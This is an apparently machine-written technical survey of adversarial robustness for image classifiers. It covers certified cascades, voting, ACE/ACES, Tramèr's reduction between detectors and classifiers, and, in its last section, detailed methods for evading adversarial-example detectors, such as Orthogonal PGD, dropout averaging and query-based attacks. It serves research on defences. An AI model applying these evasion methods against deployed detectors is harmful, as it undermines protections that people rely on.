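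A cascade is also safe if all its stages try to certify the same classifier. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) describes CORE, which tries fast proof methods first and uses slower, tighter ones only where those fail. The stages can't certify conflicting labels, because the label always comes from the same network. Similarly, *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* (2023) computes several certified distances from one model's outputs and keeps the largest.

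### Requiring robustness at twice the distance

A cascade of different networks can keep its guarantee for an input x if the first network gives the same label everywhere within 2ε of x, where ε is the budget. If an altered input x′ is within ε of x, every point within ε of x′ is within 2ε of x. An exact certifier would therefore certify x′ too, and the later networks would never answer. Practical certifiers can miss proofs, so they might not certify every such x′.

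Blum, Montasser and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Barely Robust Learners*, used this idea to show that many slightly robust networks can form a very robust cascade. Suppose that a training method always produces a network that is robust over 2ε on at least a share β of the inputs it trains for. Then a cascade of

T = ln(2/η) / β

networks has a robust error of at most η, with high probability. If each network is robust on 10% of inputs and the target error is 1%, this takes 53 networks.

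The assumptions are hard to meet. In this example, each network's error on unaltered inputs can be at most βη/2, or 0.05%. The training method must also keep working on the inputs that all the earlier networks failed to handle, which real methods may not do. Mangal and colleagues classify this design as an unsound cascade. Its certificates for individual inputs are indeed unsound, but that doesn't contradict the theorem, which limits the average error over all inputs.

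### Voting

Mangal and colleagues proposed weighted voting as a sound alternative. Each network has a fixed weight, and the label with the most votes wins. The system certifies the winning label only if

certified votes for the winner > all uncertified votes + certified votes for any other label.

The networks that certified the winner must keep voting for it under any perturbation within the budget. The proof considers the worst case, in which all the networks without certificates switch to the same rival, and shows that the rival would still have fewer votes. In the earlier example with two networks of equal weight, the certified vote for "cat" at −0.6 only equals the uncertified vote, so the system correctly issues no certificate.

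A majority vote can certify more inputs than any network in it. Suppose three networks each correctly certify 50 of 100 images, and exactly two of them correctly certify each of 75 images. The vote then certifies all 75. This requires the networks to succeed on different sets of images that overlap enough to form majorities.

Real networks haven't shown this balance. When the members of the published cascades voted with equal weights, they certified only 0.01% of digits in the worst case, because each had learned to handle different images. Learned weights usually gave more than 99% of the vote to one network, so the result matched that network's certified accuracy. Mangal and colleagues then trained networks separately on all the data, but these handled too many of the same images. Voting didn't certify more images than the best single network in any of their reported tests.

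The best way to combine models also seems to depend on the data. *CEAR* (2026) found that a geometric median, which reduces the influence of outlying predictions, worked well when the models were confident, but that giving more weight to the stronger models worked better on harder images.

### Certifying the choice of model

A cascade can keep a weaker model if it also certifies the choice between models. Müller, Balunovic and Vechev (2021), in *Certify or Predict*, introduced a design called ACE, which has three parts: a certified network, a more accurate "core" network without certificates, and a selector that chooses between them. The output is

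S(x) = s(x)·F(x) + (1 − s(x))·G(x),

where F is the certified network, G is the core network, and s is 1 if the selector chooses F and 0 otherwise. The formula only describes a switch, since class labels aren't really added together.

ACE certifies an input only if it can prove that, throughout the ball, the selector chooses F and F gives the same label. An attacker then can't get any input in the ball sent to the core network. On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 2/255, ACE labelled 90.1% of unaltered images correctly and certified 27.5%, so most of its correct answers came without a guarantee.

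The selector can be a separate network, or it can use the entropy of F's output probabilities. Entropy is low when F strongly favours one class, so an entropy-based selector chooses F when the entropy is below a threshold θ. In the instructions for eth-sri's *ACE* code, the developers advise against trying to certify the core network, since this rarely works. They suggest training it adversarially instead, which should give the uncertified inputs some protection.

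### ACES step by step

ACE's proofs work only for fairly small networks. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Accurate*, extended the design to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Their version, ACES, uses smoothed versions of the selector and the certified network. It works as follows:

1. Run the selector and the certified network on 100 noisy copies. Record the selector's more common choice and the network's most common label.
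2. Run both on 100,000 new noisy copies, and count how often that choice and that label come up.
3. From these counts, compute a lower bound p_S on the probability of the choice and a lower bound p_A on the probability of the label. Each bound may fail with probability at most 0.0005, so both hold with at least 99.9% confidence.
4. If the choice is the certified network and both bounds are above 1/2, output its label with the certified L2 distance σ·Φ⁻¹(min(p_S, p_A)). Here σ is the noise level and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.
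5. If the choice is the core network and p_S is at least 1/2, output the core network's label for the original image, with a certified distance of zero.
6. If the choice is unclear but the two networks agree and p_A is at least 1/2, output their shared label, again with a distance of zero. Otherwise, abstain.

Suppose σ = 0.5, p_S = 0.90 and p_A = 0.98. The label alone would be safe up to a distance of 1.03, but the selector's choice is safe only up to 0.64, so ACES certifies 0.64. Without this limit, ACES would have the same fault as the earlier cascades.

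Horváth and colleagues tested ACES on 500 ImageNet photographs with σ = 0.5 and an entropy-based selector. They counted wrong answers as zero when averaging the certified distance.

| θ | Correct, unaltered | Sent to the certified network | Certified at distance 0.25 | Certified at distance 1.0 | Average certified distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 83.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 80.0% | 45.0% | 33.6% | 28.2% | 0.530 |
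| 0.2 | 75.4% | 63.8% | 43.6% | 35.8% | 0.682 |
| 0.3 | 68.8% | 78.0% | 48.4% | 39.2% | 0.744 |
| 0.6 | 57.2% | 99.8% | 51.6% | 42.0% | 0.799 |
| 1.0 | 57.2% | 100% | 51.6% | 42.2% | 0.800 |

Raising θ from 0 to 0.1 lowers accuracy on unaltered images by only 3.4 points and lets ACES certify 28.2% of images at a distance of 1.0. That distance is still small, because a change of that size spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels alters each value by less than 1/255. The 28.2% figure comes from only 500 photographs, so its standard error is about two points.

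At θ = 0.1, a system that rejected images instead of sending them to the core network would have the same certificates but leave about 55% of the photographs unlabelled. ACES labels most of these, but without any guarantee under attack. Since it reports a certified distance with each label, a user who needs the guarantee can reject any label whose distance is too short.

The main practical drawback is computing time. Testing the 500 photographs took 23.8 hours on one graphics card, or almost three minutes per photograph, although this included results for more than 100 values of θ.

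### A sound cascade of smoothed classifiers

Jeong and Shin (2023), in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, built a cascade whose certificate accounts for the earlier stages. They don't cite Mangal and colleagues, but their theorem addresses the same fault. The cascade smooths one classifier at several noise levels, starting with the highest, which can certify the largest distances but is the least accurate. If more than half of the noisy copies of an input get the same label, the cascade outputs that label. Otherwise it moves to the next lower level, and it abstains if every level fails.

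Suppose that level k answers with label ŷ. The certified distance is the smallest of these values:

- σ_k·Φ⁻¹(p), where p is a lower bound on the share of copies that level k labels ŷ
- σ_j·Φ⁻¹(1 − q_j) for each earlier level j, where q_j is an upper bound on the share of copies that level j gives to any one other label

The second value is the distance within which no earlier level can become confident enough to output a different label. For example, suppose a level with σ = 0.25 outputs "cat" with p = 0.99, which on its own would certify a distance of 0.58. If an earlier level with σ = 1 labels up to 40% of its copies "dog", that level can't output "dog" within a distance of 0.25, so the cascade certifies only 0.25.

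Before classification, a diffusion model removes the noise from each copy. Jeong and Shin fine-tuned this model to make the classifier less confident when it is wrong. With it, they certified these shares of CIFAR-10 images at various L2 distances:

| System | Distance 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low noise only (σ = 0.25) | 90.3% | 61.9% | none | none |
| High noise only (σ = 1.00) | 52.6% | 36.7% | 24.9% | 8.8% |
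| Cascade (σ = 0.25 to 1.00) | 79.6% | 40.5% | 25.0% | 8.8% |

The cascade is much more accurate than the high-noise classifier and certifies at least as many images at every distance shown. But at a distance of 0.5, it certifies far fewer images than the low-noise classifier. When a high-noise level is confident in a wrong label, the cascade returns that label without using the more accurate levels. Before fine-tuning, cascading cut the share of images with low-confidence errors from 43.8% to 5.0%, but raised the share with high-confidence errors from 7.6% to 14.5%. One version of the fine-tuning reduced the share with high-confidence errors to 11.4%.

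## How much a detector can add: the link between detecting and classifying

A cascade passes each flagged input to a second model for a label. Tramèr proved that, given enough computing time, the second model is unnecessary. Instead, we can search nearby inputs until the rejecting pipeline accepts one, then use the label it gives that input. If the pipeline is robust, this label is correct for any attack within half the original budget. A good detector can therefore be turned into a good classifier, and since good classifiers are hard to build, good detectors probably are too.

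### From a robust pipeline to a robust classifier

Suppose that a pipeline S has robust accuracy with detection A at distance ε, so for a share A of inputs x, it labels x correctly and makes no accepted error in B(x, ε). Tramèr builds a classifier F from S that never rejects. Given an input x̂, which an attacker may have altered, F works as follows:

1. Run S on x̂. If S outputs a label, output that label.
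2. If S outputs ⊥, search B(x̂, ε/2) for an input that S accepts, and output the label S gives it.
3. If there is no such input, output a random label.

F has a robust accuracy of at least A at distance ε/2. To prove this, take an x on which S is robust and any x̂ within ε/2 of it. If S accepts x̂, the label is right, because x̂ is in B(x, ε). If S rejects x̂, the search must find something, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and S accepts x. The search may find a different input x′, but by the triangle inequality

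d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

so S also gives x′ the right label. F's accuracy on unaltered inputs is at least that of S, because F copies every label that S gives them.

A one-dimensional example shows why the budget is halved. Suppose the unaltered input is a cat at 0. S outputs "cat" from −3 to 3, "dog" from 9 upwards, and ⊥ everywhere else, so it is robust on this input for a budget of 8. If an attacker moves the input to 4, S rejects it. F then searches from 0 to 8 and returns "cat", the only label S gives in that range. If the attacker could move the input to 5, F would have to search from 0 to 10 to be sure of including the original, and it might return "dog".

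Error-correcting codes have the same factor of two. Suppose a sender transmits every bit three times, so that the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because turning one valid message into the other takes three flips. But it can correct only one flip, by choosing the nearest valid message. Two flips can turn 000 into 110, which the receiver would wrongly correct to 111. In Tramèr's analogy, unaltered inputs are the valid messages and the attacker's changes are the errors.

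The theorem also turns limits on classifiers into limits on pipelines, provided the limits on classifiers hold however much computing time is allowed. If every classifier with a given clean accuracy has a robust error of at least β at distance ε, then every pipeline with that clean accuracy has a robust error with detection of at least β at distance 2ε. Tramèr's paper gives the second distance as ε/2, but this seems to be a slip, since the theorem supports only 2ε.

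### From a robust classifier to a robust pipeline

The converse starts with a classifier C that has robust accuracy A at distance ε/2. The pipeline accepts x̂ only if C gives the same label everywhere in B(x̂, ε/2). This is the same as the rule for rejecting whatever can't be certified, except that it uses half the radius and an exact search instead of a proof. The halfway-point argument for that rule also applies here, so the pipeline's robust accuracy with detection at distance ε is at least A.

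The price, as with that rule, is that system clean accuracy is also only A. The first construction has no such cost.

Tramèr states this theorem for any metric, but the proof needs a point halfway between two inputs, which some metrics don't provide. If distance is the number of changed pixels and the budget is one pixel, a ball of radius one half contains only the input itself. The pipeline would then accept every input, and the guarantee would fail. The L2 and L∞ norms don't have this problem.

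*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* generalises the converse for two classes. The pipeline rejects inputs within δε of C's decision boundary, and rejecting an alteration no larger than αε counts as an error. The pipeline's accuracy on this measure is at least C's robust accuracy at the larger of

(α + δ)ε and (1 − δ)ε.

Setting α = 0 and δ = 1/2 gives Tramèr's result. For other values of α, the best choice is δ = (1 − α)/2, which requires C to be robust at (1 + α)ε/2. If the pipeline must still label alterations of up to a quarter of the budget (α = 1/4), C has to be robust at 0.625ε, and the advantage of rejecting falls from a factor of 2 to 1.6. The paper also proves that the bound can't be improved in general.

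### What a doubled budget is worth

Ignoring computing time, detecting attacks at distance ε is as hard as classifying them correctly at ε/2. With current methods, adding a detector can at most roughly double the perturbation budget that the system can withstand.

How many percentage points this adds depends on how quickly accuracy falls as the attack budget grows. *SORA* (2026), which introduces a fast form of adversarial training, reports 48.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. For a network trained and attacked at 4/255, half that budget, it reports 66.9%, about 18 points higher.

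The best classifiers have less to gain from a detector. Tramèr used 79% as the best robust accuracy at 4/255 without extra training data. RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 but not at 4/255, so a current figure has to be estimated. Bunzel reports that the top model there labels 93.6% of images correctly without an attack and 75.28% at 8/255. If its accuracy falls at a constant rate between those budgets, it is about 84% at 4/255. The classifier Tramèr used lost accuracy a little faster at larger budgets, which suggests a slightly higher figure, and a network trained specifically for 4/255 might do better still. About 85% seems a reasonable figure to use for 2026.

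A detector should therefore add at most about ten points to the leader's 75% robust accuracy at 8/255. The converse construction would achieve this by lowering the system's clean accuracy from 93.6% to about 85%, so it would lose nearly as much on unaltered images as it gained under attack.

### Converting a published claim

Most papers on detectors don't report robust accuracy with detection. Tramèr converts their results with this rule:

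robust error with detection ≤ false positive rate + false negative rate + clean error.

The false negative rate is the share of attacked inputs that the detector accepts, or 1 minus the true positive rate. The rule holds because every failure involves a rejected unaltered input, a mislabelled unaltered input or an accepted attack. Some inputs may count more than once, so the paper's implied claim can be stronger than the one the rule gives. The rule also assumes that no attack would produce a higher false negative rate than the one reported.

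Raghuram and colleagues published a CIFAR-10 detector in 2021 with a clean accuracy of 95%, a false positive rate of up to 20% and a false negative rate of up to 19%, for attacks with an L2 budget of 4. The implied robust accuracy with detection is at least

100% − 5% − 20% − 19% = 56%.

By the first theorem, this implies that a slow classifier can reach 56% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 2, where the best classifier Tramèr knew of scored 10%. Raghuram and colleagues had used an adaptive attack, but it was probably too weak.

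Their result for handwritten digits is even less believable. The rule gives 74% for an L2 budget of 8.9, which is more than the average distance between an image of a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that budget can often replace the image with a real example of another digit.

### Fourteen detectors

Tramèr applied the rule to 14 published detectors, some of them on more than one set of images. These are the CIFAR-10 results:

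| Budget | Implied robust accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|
| L2, 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| L2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| L2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| L∞, 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| L∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| L∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| L∞, 26/255 | 80% | 44% |

The third row is a detector that Miller and colleagues published in 2019. If its 75% figure were correct, they would also have found a way to classify 75% of images correctly at an L2 distance of 1.45, which their paper did not claim. The best classifier reached 30% at that distance.

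Of the 14 detectors, 12 implied a classifier more robust than the best one known. Tramèr describes these implied classifiers as far better than the state of the art, which is true of the nine that were ahead by at least 11 points, but not of the other three, which were ahead by only 2, 4 and 7. The robustness of the best known classifiers was also measured with attacks, so the true figures may be lower and the gaps wider.

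Classifiers have improved since, but some of the claims still look implausible. The claimed 96% at 4/255 implies 96% robust accuracy at 2/255, which is higher than the current RobustBench leader's accuracy without an attack.

Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the 14 papers tested their detectors only against fixed attacks and then treated them as robust against all attacks. Stronger attacks later broke several of these detectors, as the theorem gave reason to expect.

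Certified systems make a useful comparison, because weak attacks can't inflate their figures. Tramèr compared the certified detector of Sheikholeslami and colleagues with a certified classifier from 2020:

| Detector's L∞ budget | Certified with detection | Certified classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

The close match may be partly a coincidence. The detector's figures probably count rejecting an unaltered image as safe, and if so, they would be lower on Tramèr's stricter measure. The theorem also limits certified detectors less, because a very slow classifier can certify any input by checking every image in the ball.

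The table also shows that a doubled budget can bring little benefit. At 8/255, the certified classifier scores 33% and the certified detector 37%, so rejecting inputs gains only four points.

### How far the argument reaches

F is far too slow to use if it searches exhaustively, since even a ball of radius 4/255 around a CIFAR-10 picture can contain about 10^2931 pictures. A sceptic could say that a breakthrough by such a slow classifier would not be surprising, so a detector that implies such a breakthrough isn't suspicious.

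Tramèr replies that nobody knew how to turn extra computing time into robustness. The evidence suggested that data was the limiting factor, because adversarial training reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images and fails only on new ones. F uses no more training data than the detector, and its extra computation happens only when it labels an input.

Later work complicates this reply a little, because it shows that computing power can partly substitute for data. The best network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* trained on 300 million synthetic images. But the gains are slow. By the paper's estimate, matching human accuracy at 8/255 would take about 10^30 operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of the time.

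Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, proved that a defence that does extra computation at run time, after seeing the input, can be strictly stronger than any defence that publishes a fixed model. But the proof relies on cryptographic tools such as homomorphic encryption and does not show how to build a better image classifier. Tramèr's presumption still seems sound for the detectors in the survey, many of which are simple statistical tests on a network's activations.

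F's search can also serve as an attack, even if it isn't exhaustive. If a gradient search starting within ε/2 of x finds an accepted input with the wrong label inside F's search ball, that input is within ε of x and disproves the claim of robustness on x.

The argument doesn't cover adversarial patches, which replace one contiguous block of pixels. The proof relies on the triangle inequality, which patch size doesn't obey because two small patches can add up to a change that only a very large patch could make. Suppose one patch changes a 5 × 5 block in the top left corner of a CIFAR-10 picture, and a second changes a block of the same size in the bottom right. Each changes 25 pixels, but a single patch covering both blocks must cover all 1,024.

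A detector with an implausible claimed result may still be a breakthrough, and only a successful attack or a proof can settle the matter. A plausible figure doesn't show that a detector works, either. For the detector of Yun and colleagues, the rule gives about 72% on the one-step attack at a 5% false positive rate, well below the 85% yardstick. But the classifier behind it had no robust accuracy under PGD, and the attacks in that test ignored the detector.

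### Running the converse construction

The converse is easier to approximate than the first theorem because the pipeline can use Laidlaw and Feizi's attack-based check, which rejects any image whose label PGD can change.

*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* tested this on CIFAR-10 with a search radius of about 1.4/255, chosen to reject 5% of the unaltered images that the classifier labels correctly. Under adaptive attacks at 8/255, robust accuracy with detection was about 57%, compared with 50% when the same classifiers rejected on low confidence. The small radius keeps more clean accuracy but gives up much of the possible gain, because even an exact search would guarantee only the classifier's accuracy at 6.6/255.

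Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Two Heads are Actually Better than One*, compared a similar pipeline directly with the prediction. They trained the pipeline's classifier at 4/255 and attacked the pipeline at 8/255:

| Images and network | Classifier at 8/255 | Classifier at 4/255 | Pipeline at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 47.8% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 42.9% | 60.2% | 60.1% |
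| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 18.1% | 30.7% | 30.7% |

The pipeline almost exactly matches the classifier at half the budget, a gain of 9 to 17 points. This is the best evidence that a usable system can achieve the doubling, but a stronger attack might lower the results. Palumbo and colleagues describe their usual search radius as a quarter of the budget, and with that radius the theory guarantees only the classifier's accuracy at 6/255. Elsewhere in the paper, two adversarially trained ResNet-20 pipelines with rejection score 45.8% and 63.4% under the same type of attack. The first scored 59.2% under AutoAttack, which doesn't try to get past the rejection rule.

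Their main system adds transduction, which means that it sees the whole batch of test inputs, without labels, before it settles on a model. It works in two steps:

1. Adversarially train a classifier on the training images and also on the submitted test images, using the classifier's own predictions as labels for the latter.
2. Reject each test image whose label PGD can change within the search radius.

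In theory, combining transduction with detection can work for a budget of ε if some classifier of the chosen type makes no errors at 2ε/3, whereas the known guarantee for transduction alone requires no errors at 2ε. But the theoretical method may fail to find a suitable classifier unless the 2ε condition also holds.

In practice, the system reached 81.6% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 57.9% on CIFAR-100. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reported 73.9% with the small ResNet-20 and noted that this was below Tramèr's 79%. The 81.6% result is above that older figure but below the current estimate of 85%. Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to transduction, because its proof assumes a fixed pipeline and this system changes with every batch.

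With ordinary adversarial training alone, the small ResNet-20 scores 56.4% at 4/255, far below the 73.9% reported for the transductive system at 8/255. Most of the improvement came from rejection. Removing it lowered the system's score by about 22 points, to 51.6%, while removing the training on test images lowered it only to 72.5%. By comparison, halving the perturbation budget raised the score of the same architecture by 9 points. The attack may have been too weak, since attacking a transductive system means retraining it repeatedly.

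The system is also impractical for most uses because it has to train a new model for every batch, which takes up to twice as much computation as ordinary adversarial training. Palumbo and colleagues suggest using batches about as large as the training set to spread that computation over more inputs.

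## How attackers get past the detector, and what training it against them buys

To get a wrong label out of a pipeline, an attacker needs one input x′ in B(x, ε) that the classifier mislabels (C(x′) ≠ y) and the detector accepts (D(x′) = 0). An attack aimed only at the classifier isn't designed to get past the detector.

A robust classifier leaves the attacker fewer inputs to choose from. Suppose that inputs are single numbers, the unaltered input is a cat at 0, and the budget is 8. The detector accepts everything below 3 and everything between 4 and 5. If an ordinary classifier labels inputs "dog" from 2 upwards, the attacker can use any number between 2 and 3 or between 4 and 5. If an adversarially trained classifier labels inputs "dog" only from 6 upwards, the detector rejects every input within the budget that the classifier mislabels. Protecting this input takes both the detector and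 adversarial training, because the attacker could use 7 if there were no detector and 2.5 if the classifier were the ordinary one.

Against known attacks, the detector has to protect almost every image when paired with an ordinary classifier, but only about a quarter of them when paired with one of the best adversarially trained classifiers. Researchers have mostly attacked detectors that protect ordinary classifiers, and the success rates below come from those systems.

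### What the attacker knows

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) distinguishes three kinds of attacker. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know there is a detector. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the parameters of both the classifier and the detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows how the developer built and trained the defence but doesn't have its parameters.

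The limited-knowledge attacker can train a copy of the defence on similar data, attack the copy, and submit the results to the real system. Carlini and Wagner tried this on handwritten digits with a classifier that had an extra class for attacked images. They trained two versions on separate halves of the data, and 98% of the adversarial examples made for one version also worked on the other. The average L2 change was 5.3, compared with 5.1 for classifiers without the extra class. Keeping the parameters secret therefore gave this defence very little protection.

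### One loss for both aims

The usual way to pursue both aims is to minimise a weighted sum,

L(x′) + λ·g(x′).

Here L is low when the classifier gives the wrong label the attacker wants, g is the detector's suspicion score, and λ sets the detector's weight. The detector accepts x′ if g(x′) is below 0.

λ is hard to choose. Suppose at some point in the search the gradient of L is (1, 0) and the gradient of g is (−0.8, 0.6), so the two partly oppose each other. For a small step against the gradient of the weighted sum, L changes in proportion to −(1 − 0.8λ) and g in proportion to −(λ − 0.8). Both fall only if λ is between 0.8 and 1.25. With a smaller λ the image becomes more suspicious to the detector, and with a larger one the classifier moves back towards the correct label. If the gradient of L is ten times as long at a later point, the useful range there is 8 to 12.5, so no single λ works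 throughout the search.

Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, use the term "perturbation waste" for a search that uses up its budget on fooling either the classifier or the detector long after it has succeeded, while still failing to fool the other. For example, the search might raise the classifier's confidence in "dog" from 60% to 99.99% while the detector still rejects the image.

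Carlini and Wagner avoided a separate weight by merging the two networks into one function with an extra class. If Z_i is the classifier's score for label i, and Z_D is the detector's output, which is positive when it rejects, then the extra class gets the score

(Z_D + 1) · (the highest Z_i).

If the highest label score is 5, for "dog", the extra class scores 7 and wins when Z_D is 0.4, but scores 4 and loses to "dog" when Z_D is −0.2. As long as the highest label score is positive, "dog" can win only if the classifier labels the image "dog" and the detector accepts it. The attacker can then run an ordinary attack on the merged function.

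### Selective and Orthogonal PGD

Bryniarski and colleagues proposed two versions of PGD that need no weight. One of them, Selective PGD, works on one condition at a time. It follows the gradient of L until the classifier outputs the target label, then follows the gradient of g. It returns to L if the label stops being the target.

Yin and colleagues had already used this kind of switching in 2019. They first tried a merged function like the one above, but the search often got stuck, with the label flipping back and forth while the detector kept rejecting the image. Switching between the two losses made the attack stronger.

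Steps taken for one condition can still undo progress on the other. In the example above, a step of length 1 against the gradient of L lowers L by 1 but raises g by 0.8. Orthogonal PGD removes the part of each step that would affect the other condition:

- While the label isn't the target, v = ∇L − (∇L·∇g / ‖∇g‖²)·∇g.
- Once it is, v = ∇g − (∇g·∇L / ‖∇L‖²)·∇L.

The attack then moves against v and projects the result back into the budget. In the example, ∇L·∇g is −0.8 and ‖∇g‖² is 1, so

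v = (1, 0) + 0.8·(−0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, 0.48).

This direction is at right angles to ∇g, so a small step leaves the suspicion score unchanged. L still falls, but at 60% of the rate of a direct step of the same length.

The score stays constant only for small steps, because the gradients change as the image changes. Standard L∞ PGD also uses only the signs of the gradient, so its steps are no longer at a right angle to the gradient of g. Here the signs of v are (1, 1), and a step against that direction would raise g by 0.2 for every 1 that L falls, which is still much less than 0.8.

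### Steps without a usable gradient

Some detectors contain a step, such as rounding or counting, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. This stops a gradient attack without making the detector more accurate, and the attacker can often get around it by substituting a similar step with a nonzero gradient.

One of the detectors that Bryniarski and colleagues attacked borrows from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images. It rounds the differences between neighbouring pixels to whole numbers and counts how often each pair of values occurs in succession. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves every count the same, so the attack replaces the exact counts with a substitute that responds to small changes. In the substitute, each difference adds its unrounded value divided by its rounded value, so a difference of 2.4 adds 1.2 instead of 1. The attacker uses the substitute's gradient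 to choose which way to move each pixel, but still checks whether the attack has succeeded using the exact counts.

Attackers don't need a substitute for some steps. One early defence blurred each image by averaging every 3 × 3 block of pixels before classifying it. Carlini and Wagner pointed out that this is the same as adding a layer to the network, so they attacked the longer network directly. The blurring did not increase how much they had to change the images to fool the network.

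### Averaging over randomness

A detector can also use randomness that the attacker can't predict. Feinman and colleagues designed one in 2017 that runs the classifier many times with dropout, which switches off a random selection of its internal units on each run. If F_r(x) is the vector of output probabilities on run r, the suspicion score is

U(x) = average of ‖F_r(x)‖² − ‖average of F_r(x)‖².

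This is zero if every run gives the same probabilities and grows as they disagree.

Carlini and Wagner first attacked this detector with a merged function, but it still caught 60% of their adversarial examples. They attributed the failure to their loss: U is computed from probabilities, which vary by several orders of magnitude during the search, so no fixed weight in the loss worked throughout. They then drew a set of random dropout patterns, treated each as a fixed network, and minimised the average loss over all of them. If many of these networks give an image the same wrong label, another will probably do so too, which makes U low. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

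A researcher who had stopped after the first attempt would have reported a detection rate of 60% against a perfect-knowledge attacker.

### Attackers who see only the outputs

An attacker without the parameters can estimate gradients by submitting many slightly different images and comparing the outputs. Some of these attacks need the classifier's probabilities, and others only its labels. *AdvQDet* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that Square Attack needed an average of only 17 queries per image to fool an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, with an L∞ budget of 0.05.

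If the system shows its rejections, an attacker can use them to find the boundary between images the detector accepts and images it rejects. The attacker starts with one image of each kind, submits the image halfway between them, and repeats this on the half that contains the boundary. Ten queries locate a point on the boundary to within about a thousandth of the original distance between the two images. The attacker can then search along the boundary for an image that the classifier mislabels.

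One countermeasure is a second kind of detector, which compares each query with earlier ones, since these attacks submit long series of similar images. But attackers can use visible rejections against this kind too. An adaptive method called OARS changes its step size and redraws its queries so that they look less alike. In tests by Wang and colleagues, attacks using OARS succeeded between 37% and 100% of the time against two such detectors, Blacklight and PIHA. Without OARS, attacks on the same detectors succeeded 1% and 5% of the time on average.

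When a new query closely resembles an earlier one, Wang and colleagues recommend that the system return the stored answer to the earlier query instead of visibly rejecting the new one. The attacker then learns nothing new about the classifier, and an ordinary user who submits nearly the same photograph twice gets a sensible answer. But if the system returns exact probabilities, an attacker could notice that two different images received identical numbers, so the method probably hides more when the system returns only labels.

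The detector AdvQDet uses an image encoder trained to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same picture. It caught 99% of attacks within five queries, and none of the attacks enhanced with OARS succeeded. It has to store and search past queries, and storing 100 queries for each of one million users would need about 191 gigabytes. It also can't stop an attacker who builds the adversarial example using a copy of the classifier and submits it once.

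### Retries

A small chance of success is enough for an attacker who can try many times. If each attempt has a 5% chance of passing and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 passes is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%.

To keep the risk over 50 attempts below 5%, the developer would have to reduce the chance per attempt to about 0.1%.

Real attempts are rarely fully independent. A detector without randomness always gives the same output for the same input, so the attacker has to vary something, such as the starting point of the search, the target label or the original image. If 5% of images are always vulnerable and the rest never are, 50 attempts on one image are no better than one. Trying 50 different images would still give a 92% chance of at least one success, which is enough for an attacker who doesn't mind which image gets through.

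A perfect-knowledge attacker can make all these attempts in private and submit only the one that works, so the operator sees no failures. An attacker without the parameters may cause dozens of rejections that the operator could notice.

### How published detectors have fared

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers, most of them published within the previous year. Six were much weaker than their designers had believed, even against a zero-knowledge attacker, because the attack was stronger. One detector, which reads the classifier's activations, caught 99% of simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, it caught 81% while rejecting 28% of unaltered images.

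With perfect knowledge, Carlini and Wagner got past all ten. They measured each detector by how much it increased the average L2 change that a successful attack needed:

| What the detector uses | Images | Change needed without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extra class for attacked images | Digits | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| A separate network that reads the image | Digits | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| A network that reads activations | CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
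| Density of activations | Digits | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Disagreement under dropout | Digits | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Disagreement under dropout | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

The dropout detector did best overall, forcing attackers to make changes about five times larger on CIFAR-10. But even the larger change, 1.1, would alter each colour value by only about 5/255 if spread evenly, which is within the usual budget and still invisible. The density detector did best on digits but was useless on CIFAR-10, where it rated the adversarial example as more typical than the original photograph in 80% of cases.

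Another detector worked on images of digits because their border pixels are almost always exactly zero and ordinary attacks change them slightly. An attacker who leaves the border unchanged avoids this signal. Carlini and Wagner therefore advised researchers to test on more than digits, to attack their own detectors with full knowledge of how they work, and to report the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate.

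Later designers had this advice, but their detectors did little better. Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four from 2019 to 2021 that nobody had yet broken:

- The trapdoor detector plants patterns in the classifier during training that are meant to lure attacks, then looks for the activations they cause.
- Dense Layer Analysis uses a second network that reads the classifier's activations.
- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier with a second one that sees a transformed copy of the image.
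- The fourth is the steganalysis detector described above.

The table shows the share of attacks that both produced a randomly chosen wrong label and got past the detector. The false positive rate was 5% except in the last column.

| Detector | Designers' figure, budget 0.01 | Orthogonal, 0.01 | Selective, 0.01 | Orthogonal, 8/255 | Orthogonal, 8/255, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
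| Trapdoor | 2% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 92% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 37.4% | 83.0% | 100% | 71.8% |
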